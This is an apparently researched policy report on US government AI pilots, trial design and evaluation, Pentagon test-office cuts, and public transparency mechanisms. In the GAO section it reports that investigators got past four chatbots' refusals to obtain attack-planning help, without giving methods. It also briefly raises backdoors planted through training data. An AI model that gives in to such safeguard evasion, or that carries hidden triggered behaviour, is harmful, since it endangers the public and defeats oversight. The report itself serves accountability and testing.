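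| Who pays | Not disclosed | Companies donate services | OpenAI subsidises access | Taxpayers, up to $100 million |
| Who chooses participants | No outside participants reported | Texas Cyber Command takes enquiries; criteria not published | Not disclosed | CISA, with priority for small and public operators |
| Data the company may see | Government code, depending on the set-up | Weaknesses found in utilities' systems | Code, settings and weaknesses | Depends on CISA's contracts |
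| Reporting | None announced | None announced | Guidance and lessons promised | No duty described by Starks |

The OpenAI pilot is the only one of the three working arrangements with a public promise to share its findings. The Center for Internet Security (2026) says it will produce guidance, lessons and recommendations for other public bodies. It hasn't given a date or said whether these will include figures.

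### Results so far

None of the three appears to have published a measured result by early December 2026. For Mythos, the best evidence comes from two unnamed people who told Reuters that CISA's audits had found a "large number" of vulnerabilities. Reuters couldn't establish how serious they were or how much code the team had checked.

OpenAI says that in an earlier round of help it offered states and utilities hit by the July attacks up to $1 million in credits, along with technical support. It says teams reviewed code and settings, developed fixes and confirmed that they worked while the water kept running. The company is reporting on its own product, and it doesn't give the number of utilities or fixes.

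Its other figures measure interest in the programme. About 2,000 organisations and workspaces have approval to use Daybreak, and a meeting for utilities drew participants from 40 states and the District of Columbia. The utilities at the meeting serve more than half the US population, but many may have done no more than attend.

### What a free service can cost

Suppose a water utility with one IT employee accepts free access to an AI model in October. The model checks the settings of the pump controllers and some old billing software, and lists 60 possible flaws. By March, when the free credit runs out, the employee has fixed the worst 15.

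OpenAI wants defenders to use up the $1 billion within six months, and its announcement doesn't give a price for afterwards. New flaws will keep appearing, so the utility will need a service for years. By the time the town has to pay, the employee will be used to one company's tool, so the town will be in a weak bargaining position, like an agency after the $1 ChatGPT trial. The federal rules against vendor lock-in apply only to federal agencies, so they wouldn't help the town.

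The utility also has 45 unfixed flaws, and a list of them would be very useful to an attacker. OpenAI's announcement doesn't specify how long the company keeps such findings or which of its staff can read them. Its ordinary customer terms may cover this, but the public can't tell whether those terms apply to the pilot. It is fair to ask OpenAI in particular about this because its models played a part in the Hugging Face breach.

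Keeping every utility's findings separate would also be a mistake. If 200 towns have the same faulty controller, whoever sees all their results can warn the others after the first discovery. Texas Cyber Command wants to map weaknesses across the state's water sector for a similar reason. A public body such as CISA, which already keeps a catalogue of flaws that attackers are exploiting, is better suited to hold that map than a supplier that also sells the repairs.

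Donations also leave less of a public record. A town that buys a security service normally has a contract, a price and a budget line that residents can question. A donated service may leave only a set of terms that someone accepted online. FOIA applies to CISA but not to OpenAI or the Center for Internet Security, so much of what outsiders learn about the MS-ISAC pilot will depend on what OpenAI and the Center choose to publish. OpenAI has little reason to publicise cases where a utility tried Daybreak and found it useless.

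### The case for accepting it anyway

Utilities need help now, as the July attacks showed, and public money is short. Gottheimer says the main federal grant programme for state and local cybersecurity has had no new money for more than a year. If a town turns down free help because it might have to pay for it in 2028, its pumps will still be connected to the internet this winter.

That is a good reason to accept the help, but it doesn't explain why the terms have to be so vague. One IT employee can't negotiate with OpenAI or Microsoft, but MS-ISAC and Texas Cyber Command can negotiate once for all participants. They could ask each company to delete a utility's data when the utility leaves the pilot, keep that data out of training, hand over the findings in a form another firm can use, and state at the start what the price will be after the pilot. They could also require a count of the serious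 flaws found and fixed. These terms need not delay the work by more than a few days, and the companies have an obvious interest in being seen to agree.

The shortage of public money is also partly a choice. The government cut CISA's staff and ended its support for MS-ISAC before the attacks, and donated services make it easier to leave both cuts in place. A proposal for 2027 from some senators, released on 12 November, would instead give CISA about $2.68 billion, $77 million more than in 2026, and keep a cybersecurity adviser for every state and territory. It would set aside at least $5 million for security testing with AI, but only for federal civilian agencies, so the utilities would still rely on donations.

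## How to tell whether a pilot worked

American security agencies have mostly judged their AI pilots by how many people took part or how much participants liked the tool. Homeland Security did so in 2024, and the cyber defence pilots of 2026 have not yet produced stronger published evidence. Other governments have published more careful trials, some involving work similar to a security agency's. These trials show how to evaluate a pilot well and how far users' impressions can differ from measured results.

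### Three questions and their tests

An official who says a pilot "worked" may mean that nothing went wrong, that staff did better work, or that nobody outside the agency suffered. Each claim needs different evidence.

| Question | Test that answers it | When to run it |
|---|---|---|
| Is the model safe enough to try? | Security tests and attempts to make it misbehave, using invented or public data | Before it handles real files |
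| Does it improve the work? | A comparison of similar tasks done with and without it | During the pilot |
| Does it harm the people the work affects? | Checks of its output against the original records, and a follow-up of what happened to those people | During the pilot and afterwards |

The capability tests that CAISI and AISI run on unreleased models help with safety, but a model can pass them and still be useless to an analyst. A tool can also save an officer an hour a day while making it more likely that police search the wrong house. This kind of harm is the easiest to miss because user surveys don't include the people whose homes are searched.

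### Designing the trial

Homeland Security Investigations tried a tool that summarises investigative reports. An agency planning a similar pilot should first measure how long its staff take to summarise reports and how often their summaries contain a serious error. An error might count as serious if the summary leaves out or misstates a fact that would change what an investigator does next. Without this baseline, the agency can't tell whether the tool's mistakes are worse than those its staff already make.

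The agency also needs a comparison group that does the same kind of work in the same weeks without the tool. It should choose at random who gets the tool, because volunteers tend to be keener on new software and may be better at using it.

The agency should write down what it will measure and what counts as a pass before any results come in, because officials who choose the measure afterwards can nearly always find something that improved. A pass might require the tool to cut the average time per task by a fifth without raising the rate of serious errors by more than one percentage point.

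People who did not build the tool should then check the summaries against the original reports, without knowing which summaries the tool wrote. The team should have a stopping rule that sets out what would end the trial early, such as the tool showing a file to someone who isn't entitled to see it. The team should also set when it may look at the results, because a team that looks every week and stops at the first good week will declare success too often.

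Finally, someone other than the pilot's managers should review the costs and errors and decide whether to use the tool more widely. A successful trial with 50 trained users isn't enough to justify giving it to 5,000.

### How many reports the agency must check

If 2 per cent of the summaries staff write contain a serious error, and 4 per cent do with the tool, an agency that handles 50,000 reports a year would produce 1,000 more summaries with a serious error each year.

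Statisticians usually design a trial so that it has an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference of the chosen size (its "power") and a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm if there is no difference. For two groups of equal size, the number of reports needed in each is roughly:

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.02 × 0.98 + 0.04 × 0.96) ÷ (0.04 − 0.02)² ≈ 1,140

The 1.96 comes from the 5 per cent false alarm rate and the 0.84 from the 80 per cent power. The middle bracket measures how much the error counts would vary by chance. The last term is the square of the difference the agency wants to detect, so detecting a small difference takes a very large sample. With 1,140 reports in each group, checkers would expect to find about 23 serious errors without the tool and 46 with it.

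Suppose the agency instead asks 50 users whether they are satisfied. Even if each has checked one summary perfectly, they would expect to find two errors in total at an error rate of 4 per cent, and one at 2 per cent. Luck can easily hide a difference that small, because even at the 4 per cent rate there is a 40 per cent chance that the 50 users find one error or none.

Real users would do worse, because someone who reads only the summary won't notice what it left out, so all 50 could sincerely praise a tool that had doubled the error rate.

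The same 50 people could still supply a large enough sample. If each handled 23 reports with the tool, the agency would have 1,150 summaries to check, and another 1,150 from the comparison group. Checking would be the largest expense. At half an hour a report, checking all 2,300 would take one person about 30 working weeks, or ten people about three weeks. The agency would need somewhat more reports if some users make far more mistakes than others, because each extra report from the same user would then add less information.

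A smaller trial can still rule out a large rise in errors, because detecting a rise from 2 to 8 per cent takes only about 200 reports in each group. But a small trial that finds no difference hasn't shown that the tool is harmless. Even if the tool adds no errors, the agency would need about 3,100 reports in each group to show that it raises the error rate by no more than one percentage point.

### What the Copilot trials measured

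The best-known government trials tested Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant built into Word, Outlook and other office programs. Australia ran one of the first, with about 5,765 licences across 56 agencies. In the Digital Transformation Agency's *Evaluation of the whole-of-government trial of Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2024), 69 per cent of those who answered the final survey agreed that it made them faster, and 61 per cent that it improved their work. The participants were volunteers, and they estimated the benefits themselves.

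The Digital Transformation Agency's *Productivity* puts those estimates at an average of 1.1 hours a day saved on summarising, an hour on first drafts and 0.8 hours on searching for information. Together these would come to nearly three hours a day, although only a third of participants used Copilot daily. The agency says the figures are probably an upper bound. Many participants also checked everything Copilot wrote for mistakes, which used up some of the time they had saved.

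The Australian Treasury evaluated its own part of the trial, which covered 218 staff over 14 weeks, and surveyed managers as well as users. Its *Evaluation of a trial of generative AI (Copilot) in The Treasury* found Copilot useful for basic administrative tasks but of limited value for complex work.

Britain's largest trial gave Copilot to 20,000 civil servants. The Government Digital Service's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025) reported a widely quoted saving of 26 minutes a day, based on users' own estimates and without a comparison group. *An Evaluation of DWP's Microsoft 365 Copilot Trial* (2026), from the Department for Work and Pensions, improved on this by comparing survey answers from 1,716 users and 2,535 non-users. After adjusting for differences such as grade, type of job and enthusiasm for AI, the department estimated a saving of 19 minutes a day. One would expect a lower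 figure from a stricter method, but the two trials also covered different staff. The department had no baseline, did not assign licences at random and still relied on what people said about their own time.

The Department for Business and Trade went further and watched people work. In late 2024 it gave out 1,000 Copilot licences, about 30 per cent of them to randomly chosen staff, and asked users to keep a diary of their tasks for a week. It then timed six people with Copilot and five without it on set tasks, and an analyst marked the results without knowing who had used the tool. *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025) lets readers compare the diaries with the timed tasks.

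| Task | Average saving in diaries | Measured difference with Copilot | Accuracy with and without Copilot (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising reports or research | 48 minutes | 29 minutes faster | 4 and 2.5 |
| Writing emails | 12 minutes | 13 seconds faster | 4.3 and 4 |
| Making slides | None | 8 minutes faster | 1.5 and 5 |
| Analysing data | 36 minutes | 4 minutes slower | 1.5 and 2.7 |

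The diary figures allow for output that people threw away and for tasks they did only because they had Copilot. The tasks in the diaries were different from the set tasks, and 11 people are far too few to settle anything. Still, users believed that Copilot saved them time on data analysis, while the people the department watched were slower with it and made more mistakes. With Copilot, people made slides faster but much less accurately. The slides would have counted as a success if the department had measured only time.

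None of this was apparent from the satisfaction ratings. In the diaries, 72 per cent of respondents were satisfied with Copilot and fewer than 1 per cent were dissatisfied, though 22 per cent had noticed it present false information as fact. The department found no robust evidence that the time saved had made anyone more productive, but it had collected little data on this.

Newer surveys have the same weakness. *Is generative AI really changing public sector work?* (Esnaashari, Sippy and colleagues, 2026) reports that 79 per cent of public sector AI users say AI has made them more productive. The survey covered 3,362 workers in ten countries in March 2025, using an online panel that does not represent the whole workforce. The answers are good evidence that people like the tools, but weaker evidence that the tools make them more productive.

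All these trials tested software from 2024 or early 2025, and today's models are much better, so the figures are a poor guide to what an agency should buy now. The gap between self-reported and measured time depends more on how people judge their own time than on the model, so a better model won't necessarily close it.

### Two trials closer to casework

The Central Bank of Ireland ran a small experiment that a security agency could copy (Fitzpatrick, Kelly and colleagues, *Assessing Generative AI value in a public sector context*, 2025). The researchers registered their plan in advance and first tested 143 staff without AI to establish a baseline. They then randomly chose who would use an AI tool for the main task. Some staff answered questions about a long insurance document, and others analysed a set of data. The markers did not know who had used the tool.

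On the document task, the group with AI scored 17 per cent higher and took 33 minutes on average instead of 50. On the data task, it scored 12 per cent lower and saved no significant time. An agency that had tested the tool only on the document task would have expected it to help with both.

AI users also did worse on questions that required combining facts from several parts of a document. This is a concern for investigators, who often have to connect a name on page 3 with an address on page 40. The experiment was large enough to detect differences in average scores, but not to compare rare, serious errors.

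Britain's Home Office tested a tool that summarises transcripts of asylum interviews, which is very close to the worked example. Its *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) reports that caseworkers with the tool reviewed a transcript 23 minutes faster than a comparison group, a saving of 32 per cent, based on times that caseworkers logged themselves.

Technical specialists checked every summary before a caseworker saw it, and removed 9 per cent because they were inaccurate or left something out. This protected applicants, but it means the trial tested a tool with its known errors removed. The 23-minute figure also excludes the specialists' time.

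The Home Office concluded that the tool had not affected the quality of decisions. The evidence for this is thin, because the trial logged 334 cases with the tool and 95 without, and reviewers checked only a sample of the decisions. By the calculation above, a trial of this size could easily miss a doubling of rare errors. The department was more cautious in its conclusions about harm to particular groups. It found no significant difference in outcomes for the most common nationality, but said it had too few cases to test every group.

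The evaluation recommended fixing the tool's limitations before a full rollout and monitoring it closely from the start. In *Asylum*, a written answer to Parliament, the minister Norris (2026) confirmed that the tool went into operation in April 2026. An MP had asked how the department would keep inaccurate summaries from caseworkers. Norris replied that caseworkers must read all the evidence anyway, and that arrangements for evaluation and feedback were still "being set out". He didn't say whether specialists would go on checking each summary. If they have stopped, using the tool is now riskier than it was in the trial.

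### The dispute over testing before the Pentagon awards

When the Pentagon announced its four AI prototype agreements in July 2025, DefenseScoop asked whether the department had tested the companies' models beforehand. A defence official replied that the department would assess "both the opportunities and risks" during the prototyping and was using "risk management practices" throughout, but declined to elaborate.

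Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute thought this was the wrong order. She argued that military and safety-critical systems have always needed an independent assessment to back up the maker's claims, and that such assessments usually take much longer than the department took to make these awards. She accepted that some research contracts don't need one, but argued that contracts announced as a way to meet critical national security challenges do.

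In her view, experiments carry risks. Someone may have used a model's training data to plant a hidden behaviour that appears only in particular circumstances. Even clerical uses can do damage, because small errors in routine documents build up and affect military decisions. She also cited a recent episode in which Grok praised Hitler after xAI changed its instructions, as evidence of how easily a developer can steer a model.

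Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first led the Pentagon's joint AI centre, was happy for the department to "play around" with the models. But he wanted it to see the companies' own test results and run tests itself before relying on the models in operations. His main complaint was the official's silence about testing. He thought the official could simply have promised to work closely with the companies on it. When Shanahan ran the centre, he talked publicly about testing without revealing anything sensitive, because he felt he owed it to people.

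The department is right that a prototype is the place to test whether a model improves a logistics planner's work, since nobody can find out until a planner has tried it. But Khlaaf was asking mainly about safety, and the department could do much of that testing first, on an isolated computer with invented files. It could sign the award before finishing those tests, since an award alone puts no military data at risk, but it needed to finish them before the models handled real files. The official didn't promise that when answering.

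In its reply to DefenseScoop, Anthropic cited its own safety testing, a certificate under an international standard for managing AI, and public rankings of how well its models resist manipulation. These are useful signs of a careful company, but none is an independent test of a military use.

### The cut to the Pentagon's test office

Khlaaf also saw a signal in what had happened to the Pentagon's own testing office, the Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation. The office checks whether weapons work in realistic conditions and reports to the defence secretary and Congress. Congress created it in 1983, after scandals over poor testing of weapons such as the M16 rifle.

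On 27 May 2025, seven weeks before three of the four AI awards, Hegseth ordered cuts to the Pentagon's operational testing office. The Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025) justifies the cuts by citing "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that slowed the delivery of new systems. According to Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025), the office would shrink from 94 staff to 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one leader. GAO counted only authorised civilian posts and found a fall from 126 to 30.

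That count appears in an August 2026 letter from members of the two armed services committees, published by the Office of Senator Warren (2026). The letter also quotes GAO's findings on the effects. The number of programmes under oversight fell from 265 to 173. Staff had to cover more programmes, or subjects they didn't know well, and for about two months they had no access to a central store of test data. GAO concluded that the military was now more likely to receive weapons with undocumented faults.

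A $200 million software prototype is small compared with a major weapon programme, so the office might not have tested the four AI systems even before its staff was cut. But the cut removed independent experts whom the department could have asked for help with those systems. GAO also reported concerns that the armed services were using rapid prototyping to avoid operational testing. The office was overseeing only 15 of about 110 projects on one fast-track route. *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (Military Times, 2026) says that route is outside the office's formal mandate.

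Toh and Ayoub report that the Pentagon has also sharply cut back its work on assessing risks to civilians, and that many claims about how well military AI works remain untested.

Congress has since pushed back against the cuts. The defence act for 2026 requires the secretary to request enough money for the test office to carry out its legal duties. In a statement accompanying the 2026 spending law, lawmakers told the office to report within 60 days on how the cuts had affected testing, but it had not done so by May 2026. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), published at the end of June, raises the question of whether the law should explicitly require the office to oversee fast-track and classified programmes.

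The department has been slow to change its testing rules. In December 2025 GAO made 13 recommendations, including that programmes involve testers when planning a purchase and collect users' views throughout. The department fully accepted seven, but according to the committee members' letter, it had not acted on any of the 13 by August 2026. By then it had also taken the test office's unclassified annual reports off its website. The members asked the department to restore the reports and to provide an explanation by 26 August.

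## What outsiders can find out and what pilots could publish

When the Pentagon removed its test office's annual reports from its website, the public lost one of the few regular accounts of whether military systems work. Outsiders can still look for information about an AI pilot in spending records, agencies' lists of AI uses, documents released on request, audits, reports to Congress and court files. These sources are fairly good at showing that an agreement exists and what it costs. They seldom show how well a model performed, which is what people most need to know before a trial becomes permanent.

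### Spending records

USASpending.gov lists the supplier, amount and a short description for ordinary contracts, but omits other transaction agreements. People could find records of those agreements in the Federal Procurement Data System, which according to Poulson was the main public source on more than $100 billion of military AI contracts. In late February 2026, its website began redirecting visitors to SAM.gov, where they need an account to see the records.

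Creating a SAM.gov account is a small nuisance for someone checking one agreement. The site's limit on how fast software can download records matters more, because a researcher looking for overlooked agreements may have to search thousands.

The databases leave out classified contracts, and someone who finds the record of an unclassified one still learns little from it. Toh and Ayoub point out that the databases contain little information about a contract's purpose or progress, and none on whether the supplier delivered what it promised. If an agency buys through a reseller, the record may not name the company that developed the technology. About half of the Pentagon's other transaction agreements go to consortia, groups of companies that bid together, and the records don't always list every member or show how they divide the money.

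Some entries are false. Ronald Lovelace, a security researcher, added two fake entries for $1 payments to OpenAI to show that the system was vulnerable. He told a government inspector general about the problem in mid-2025, but both entries were still public when Poulson wrote about them in March 2026. An earlier fake entry recorded a $1 billion payment from Palantir to itself.

The Pentagon can also delete a record that has been public for years. In *Pentagon confirms erasure of Project Maven-related contract records*, Poulson reports that the entries for two contracts with ECS Federal, a technology staffing company, had disappeared. One, worth $142 million, was for drone and satellite surveillance under Project Maven. The other, worth $52.25 million, involved gathering openly available and commercial data on an Army network.

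Ten days after Poulson asked about the deletions, a defence official cited two provisions of the Federal Acquisition Regulation. One lets agencies keep a record out of the database if it is classified or would compromise national security, and the other covers agencies that the regulation doesn't bind. The official would not say which exempt agency was involved or whether the national security grounds applied.

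Deleting the records probably did little to hide the contracts from a foreign intelligence service. Poulson had written about them three years earlier, and a group called Tech Inquiry keeps copies. The deletion mostly affects ordinary readers, who can't tell that anything is missing. The Pentagon could have left a line in the database giving the date and legal reason for the removal.

### Lists of AI uses

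GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that 11 civilian agencies listed a total of 571 AI uses in their 2023 inventories and 1,110 in 2024. An inventory can reveal uses that do not appear in contract records, such as tools that an agency's own staff built.

Agencies leave out sensitive or classified uses, and their published lists have often been unreliable. According to FedScoop's *Most agency AI inventories are ‘not fully comprehensive and accurate,’ GAO reports*, a 2023 GAO review found that agencies had about 1,200 AI uses but had disclosed only about 888. Only five of the 20 agencies that filed an inventory gave full information on every use. NASA had disclosed 375 uses, but the government's combined list showed 33. Agencies blamed staff errors and unclear instructions. Those figures are old, but Homeland Security changed its inventory in July 2026 without giving reasons, so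 the lists can still be hard to rely on.

The Pentagon's inventories are secret. Toh and Ayoub cite a report that the Pentagon's unclassified spending covered more than 800 AI projects by 2023. A 2024 presidential memorandum required national security agencies to list their high-impact uses of AI, but not to share the lists with the public or even Congress. The White House was reviewing the memorandum in March 2026.

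### Requests for documents

Under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), an agency has 20 working days to decide whether to release a requested record, and can generally take another ten in unusual circumstances. If it refuses, the requester can appeal within the agency and then sue. Agencies often miss the deadline, and requesters have to go to court to enforce it, as The Intercept did to get the papers on the Pentagon's four prototype agreements.

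Several exemptions allow an agency to withhold material, and three of them matter especially for AI pilots:

- An agency can withhold information that officials have properly classified, which will often cover the missions a model supports.
- It can withhold trade secrets and confidential commercial information, which may include a developer's prices, methods and test results.
- It can withhold advice and opinions that officials exchanged before making a decision. This may cover a memo recommending for or against a tool after its trial, even though that memo could be the best account of how the trial went.

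The agency must still release any part of a record that it can reasonably separate from the exempt material. In practice, a requester may get almost nothing. The Air Force Research Laboratory paid $109,490 to Ask Sage, a company that provides generative AI to the military, for a "Generative AI Acquisition Accelerator". When reporters asked for the documents, the laboratory sent back page after page that was completely blacked out, according to 404 Media's *Air Force Documents on Gen AI Test Are Just Whole Pages of Redactions*.

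The procurement record had already given the supplier, the price and the name of the project. At least one other sentence in the file was probably safe to release, such as an explanation of what the laboratory wanted to learn. A requester could ask a court to check this, but few people would pay for a lawsuit over a purchase of that size.

Suppliers sometimes push for secrecy themselves. Toh and Ayoub report that companies selling to police and intelligence agencies have used intellectual property law and confidentiality agreements to make their customers withhold information. A company may have good reason to protect its source code, but a confidentiality agreement that does so can also keep the public from learning that an agency uses the product.

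### What auditors can see

GAO can find out much more than a journalist because it has a legal right to most agency records. Its right to a company's records is weaker under an other transaction agreement. Section 4022 normally guarantees that access only when payments exceed $5 million, and the right ends three years after the last payment. A company is exempt if, in the previous year, it made no other agreement giving a government body audit access. A senior contracting official can also waive the access requirement, but has to notify Congress and GAO first.

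The Pentagon's four AI agreements may fall below the threshold, because the spending records for three of them list a total potential value of just under $2 million each. If the agreements provide for no more than that, the law doesn't guarantee GAO access to the companies' records, and GAO would have to rely on the department's files or on any access the agreements grant.

GAO showed in 2026 that it can learn something about a model without company records. That spring, its investigators covertly tested Claude, Gemini, Grok and ChatGPT, according to MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026). All four products resisted, for example by refusing requests or suspending an account, but the investigators got round these safeguards. In less than 12 hours, each product had supplied information that could help someone carry out an attack. Outside experts helped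 check the information.

FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026) adds that GAO didn't tell the developers about the test beforehand. One developer later reviewed more than 300 of the prompts and found that its model had refused about a third, steered another third towards something less harmful and given harmless answers to the rest. The investigators still got what they wanted, so a contract that set only an overall refusal rate would have missed the problem.

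GAO accepted several limits of the test that Anthropic raised. The test covered one moment in time, included too few trials for statistical conclusions and couldn't show which product was safest. The companies said they had since improved their safeguards.

GAO published a 61-page report on 18 November that included the companies' replies, according to AP's *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks* (2026). The report left out the prompts, the methods for defeating the safeguards and the name of the product behind each result, so readers could learn that the safeguards had failed but not how to repeat the test.

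Kevin Walsh of GAO told an interviewer that the project departed somewhat from the office's usual reviews of government work. GAO could apply the same method to a government pilot, but it would need the agency's cooperation, because a model on a classified network may behave differently from the one sold to the public. GAO could also check something more ordinary, such as whether a tool leaves important facts out of its summaries. Maggie Hassan, the senator who requested the chatbot test, is due to chair the Senate's homeland security committee from January 2027 and could ask GAO for such a test.

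Inspectors general, who audit departments from within, can examine a programme while it is still running. In 2022 the Pentagon's inspector general audited the Army's augmented-reality headsets and found, according to Toh and Ayoub, that officials had not defined basic measures for testing whether soldiers would be comfortable using them in battle. A congressman disclosed in 2023 that most soldiers had reported at least one physical impairment from the headset, and by then the Army had spent about $1.5 billion.

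An inspector general can recommend changes but can't order them. The defence secretary can also stop an audit that involves certain matters, such as operational plans or intelligence, if national security requires it. Congress then gets an explanation, so a committee would at least know that the audit had been blocked.

### What Congress and the courts can learn

Congress can demand information that officials would not give a reporter. *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) describes several duties in the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026. For example, if the Pentagon waives its rules on autonomous weapons, it must tell the defence committees within 30 days and give the reason, the system involved and the expected length of the waiver. The notice must be unclassified, with a classified annex if necessary.

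The act also requires the Pentagon to develop a standard way of assessing its AI models by June 2027 and to assess its major systems by January 2028. A system counts as major only if at least 500 people in the department use it each year. Systems used solely for research, development or testing don't count until the department deploys them for operations, so the requirement could miss many prototypes.

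These dates may also be too late for OpenAI's prototype. The agreement is scheduled to end in June 2027, the same month the assessment method is due, so the department could decide on a production award before it has assessed the system. Basumallik and colleagues argue that the most powerful models may have very few users, and that Congress should ask how the Pentagon plans to assess those models.

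Intelligence agencies have a separate duty to "track and evaluate" how well their AI performs, according to Tech Policy Press' *The Good, Bad, and Really Weird AI Provisions*. Their oversight committees can therefore ask for the results, even if the public never sees them.

But a report to Congress helps only if someone there reads it and follows up. Toh and Ayoub argue that members often lack the staff and expertise to examine military technology, and gain little politically by challenging secret programmes. They cite the legal scholar Ashley Deeks, who calls AI inside a national security agency a "double black box" because outsiders can see into neither the model nor the agency. They add that commercial secrecy makes it a triple black box.

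Lawsuits have produced some of the best evidence on these pilots, even though courts almost never examine how the government conducts a war or covert surveillance. The Intercept's case revealed the contents of the four prototype agreements. Anthropic's case in California established that the company couldn't see the military's prompts or shut down a delivered model.

The public learned this because a news organisation and a rich company each had a reason to sue. A developer that is happy with its contract has no reason to sue. A person whom a model wrongly flags as a suspect might have one, but probably won't find out that a model was involved.

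### Proposals for change

Congress could improve some of these routes through the defence authorisation bill for fiscal 2027. The House passed its version on 22 July 2026, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. A Senate vote to begin debating that chamber's own version had failed on 14 July. Both chambers must pass the same text before it can become law, so any of the provisions could be dropped in negotiations.

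*Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (Field, 2026) covers the Senate provisions. The House's plan for reporting AI incidents is in the House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*. Toh and Ayoub have proposals for Congress, the White House and the Pentagon. They see the AWARE Act, a bill from Senator Peter Welch, as a starting point.

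| Proposal | What it would require | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Senate defence bill, section 817 | Public reporting of other transactions on the same terms as other contracts | Tests, incidents and results |
| Senate defence bill, section 1637 | Purchasing rules against unauthorised disclosure of government data and its use to train commercial models | Agreements outside those rules, probably including the AI prototypes |
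| House defence bill, section 1501 | A Pentagon programme to report, track and fix AI incidents and vulnerabilities | Whether the public would see any of it |
| AWARE Act | Annual reports from the Pentagon assessing AI risks | What each pilot achieved |
| Toh and Ayoub, for the White House | Unclassified summaries of high-impact systems, with links to purchase records and an account of the safeguards; waivers of one year at most | Systems that don't count as high-impact |
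| Toh and Ayoub, for the Pentagon | A stronger test office that publishes annual reports; contract rights to the data needed for audits | Pilots too small for the test office |
| Basumallik and colleagues | A new notice to Congress when an autonomous weapons waiver lasts longer than expected | Waivers of other AI rules |

Section 817 is modest, but it would fix an obvious problem. A $3.5 million agreement should not be harder to find just because officials chose one legal form over another. Section 1637 deals with a more serious risk, but it would work through the Pentagon's supplement to the Federal Acquisition Regulation. Congress would therefore need to name other transactions if it wants the ban on training to cover prototypes.

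Congress also has to decide which reports are worth having. According to Field, the Senate bill would restrict travel money until the defence secretary reports on the department's software purchasing, including its use of other transactions. The negotiators are also considering a proposal to eliminate about 40 existing reporting requirements. Officials can fairly complain if they spend weeks on reports that nobody uses. A short standard record for each pilot would be less work than a new report each time a committee becomes worried.

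### A minimum public record

An agency could publish the basic facts about a pilot on one page. It could post the page within 30 days of signing the agreement, update it after each amendment and complete it when the trial ends. The notices on autonomous weapons waivers already follow a similar model, with an unclassified document and an optional secret annex.

| Line | What the public would see | What could go in a classified annex for Congress |
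|---|---|---|
| Purpose | The task and the kind of staff who will use the tool | Named missions, units and targets |
| Legal vehicle | Type of agreement, developer's name, number of bidders | The agreement itself, if its existence is secret |
| Money | Ceiling, obligated amount and the date of each change | Sums that would reveal a secret programme |
| Data | Classes of data, whether the developer may train on them, when it must delete them | Names of databases and intelligence sources |
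| Uses | Permitted and barred uses, in the contract's own words | Uses that would reveal an operation or method |
| Tests | What the agency measures, who checks it, the pass mark and the model version | Test questions and operational scenarios |
| Incidents | Number, type and seriousness, including when there were none | Details of faults that nobody has fixed |
| Waivers | The rule, the official who waived it, the reason and the end date | Operational reasons for the waiver |
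| Result | Pass or fail on each measure, with the number of cases checked | Weaknesses that an adversary could exploit |
| Wider use | The decision, who made it, the reasons and the expected cost | Where the agency will deploy the tool |

The agency should fill in every line, even if only with "none", "not yet decided" or "withheld", and give the legal reason for withholding anything. Today outsiders can't tell these cases apart, because nothing is published in any of them. A short statement that no rules have been waived would be especially useful from Homeland Security, where the chief AI officer can waive even the department's own bans.

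The agency should publish the pass mark before the results come in, because that would make it much harder for officials to change the standard afterwards. Even if the tool summarises investigative reports, suspects could not use a target for speed and serious errors to avoid an investigation.

The same page would work for pilots that involve no payment. A water utility's record would give the price after the free period instead of a ceiling. A testing institute's record would name the developer, give the dates of access and list the dangers the institute tested for. The institute could hold back the results until the model is released.

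### The record for OpenAI's prototype

Filling in the record for the Pentagon's agreement with OpenAI shows how much is still missing almost 18 months after the award.

| Line | Known by December 2026 | Still blank |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Prototypes for "warfighting and enterprise domains" | The tasks on trial |
| Legal vehicle | Fixed-amount prototype other transaction, recorded as competed | Number of bidders |
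| Money | $200 million ceiling; $1,999,999 obligated by the end of March 2026 | Later commitments; cost of wider use |
| Data | The department may give OpenAI test datasets, mission briefings and its plans for AI | Whether OpenAI may train on military data; when it must delete the data |
| Uses | "All lawful purposes", with limits that OpenAI published | The full signed terms |
| Tests | OpenAI tests its models on "national security problem sets" | What the problems cover, who checks the answers, the pass mark |
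| Incidents | Nothing | Whether there have been any |
| Waivers | Nothing | Whether anyone has waived a rule, including GAO's right to company records |
| Result | Nothing | The whole line |
| Wider use | Extended to classified networks in February 2026 and to June 2027 | The reasons; whether a production award is planned |

The Pentagon's own notice gave the general purpose, the type of agreement and the original sums. Most of the rest came from OpenAI, a commercial copy of the spending record or The Intercept's lawsuit. The public therefore knows most about the parts that OpenAI chose to explain or that had to be disclosed because of the lawsuit.

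The gaps are worst in the lines about performance. A reader can find out the obligated amount to the dollar, but not whether the tool has passed any test. The department may have good results that it hasn't published, or it may not have set a pass mark.

Officials could disclose several of the missing details without describing a mission: the number of bidders, whether OpenAI may train on military data, whether anyone has waived a rule, and which office will judge the prototype. The contents of the "problem sets" may well belong in the annex, but if someone other than OpenAI checks the answers, that needn't be secret.

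### Objections to publishing

The security objection is valid for information about missions, intelligence sources and unfixed weaknesses. It can also apply to facts that seem harmless on their own. If six commands began testing translation tools for the same language, their public records might reveal where the military expected trouble. In that case, an agency could describe the task more broadly, or delay one line of the record and state when it will be published.

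A bad result is also sensitive while troops depend on the tool. Congress should get it at once through the annex, and the public should get it after the agency has fixed the fault or withdrawn the tool. But an adversary gains almost nothing from learning the ceiling of an agreement that the Pentagon has already announced, or the name of the office that scores the tests. GAO's report on the chatbots and the British AI Security Institute's reports on unsafe models show that a government body can publish a worrying result without the details that would make publication dangerous.

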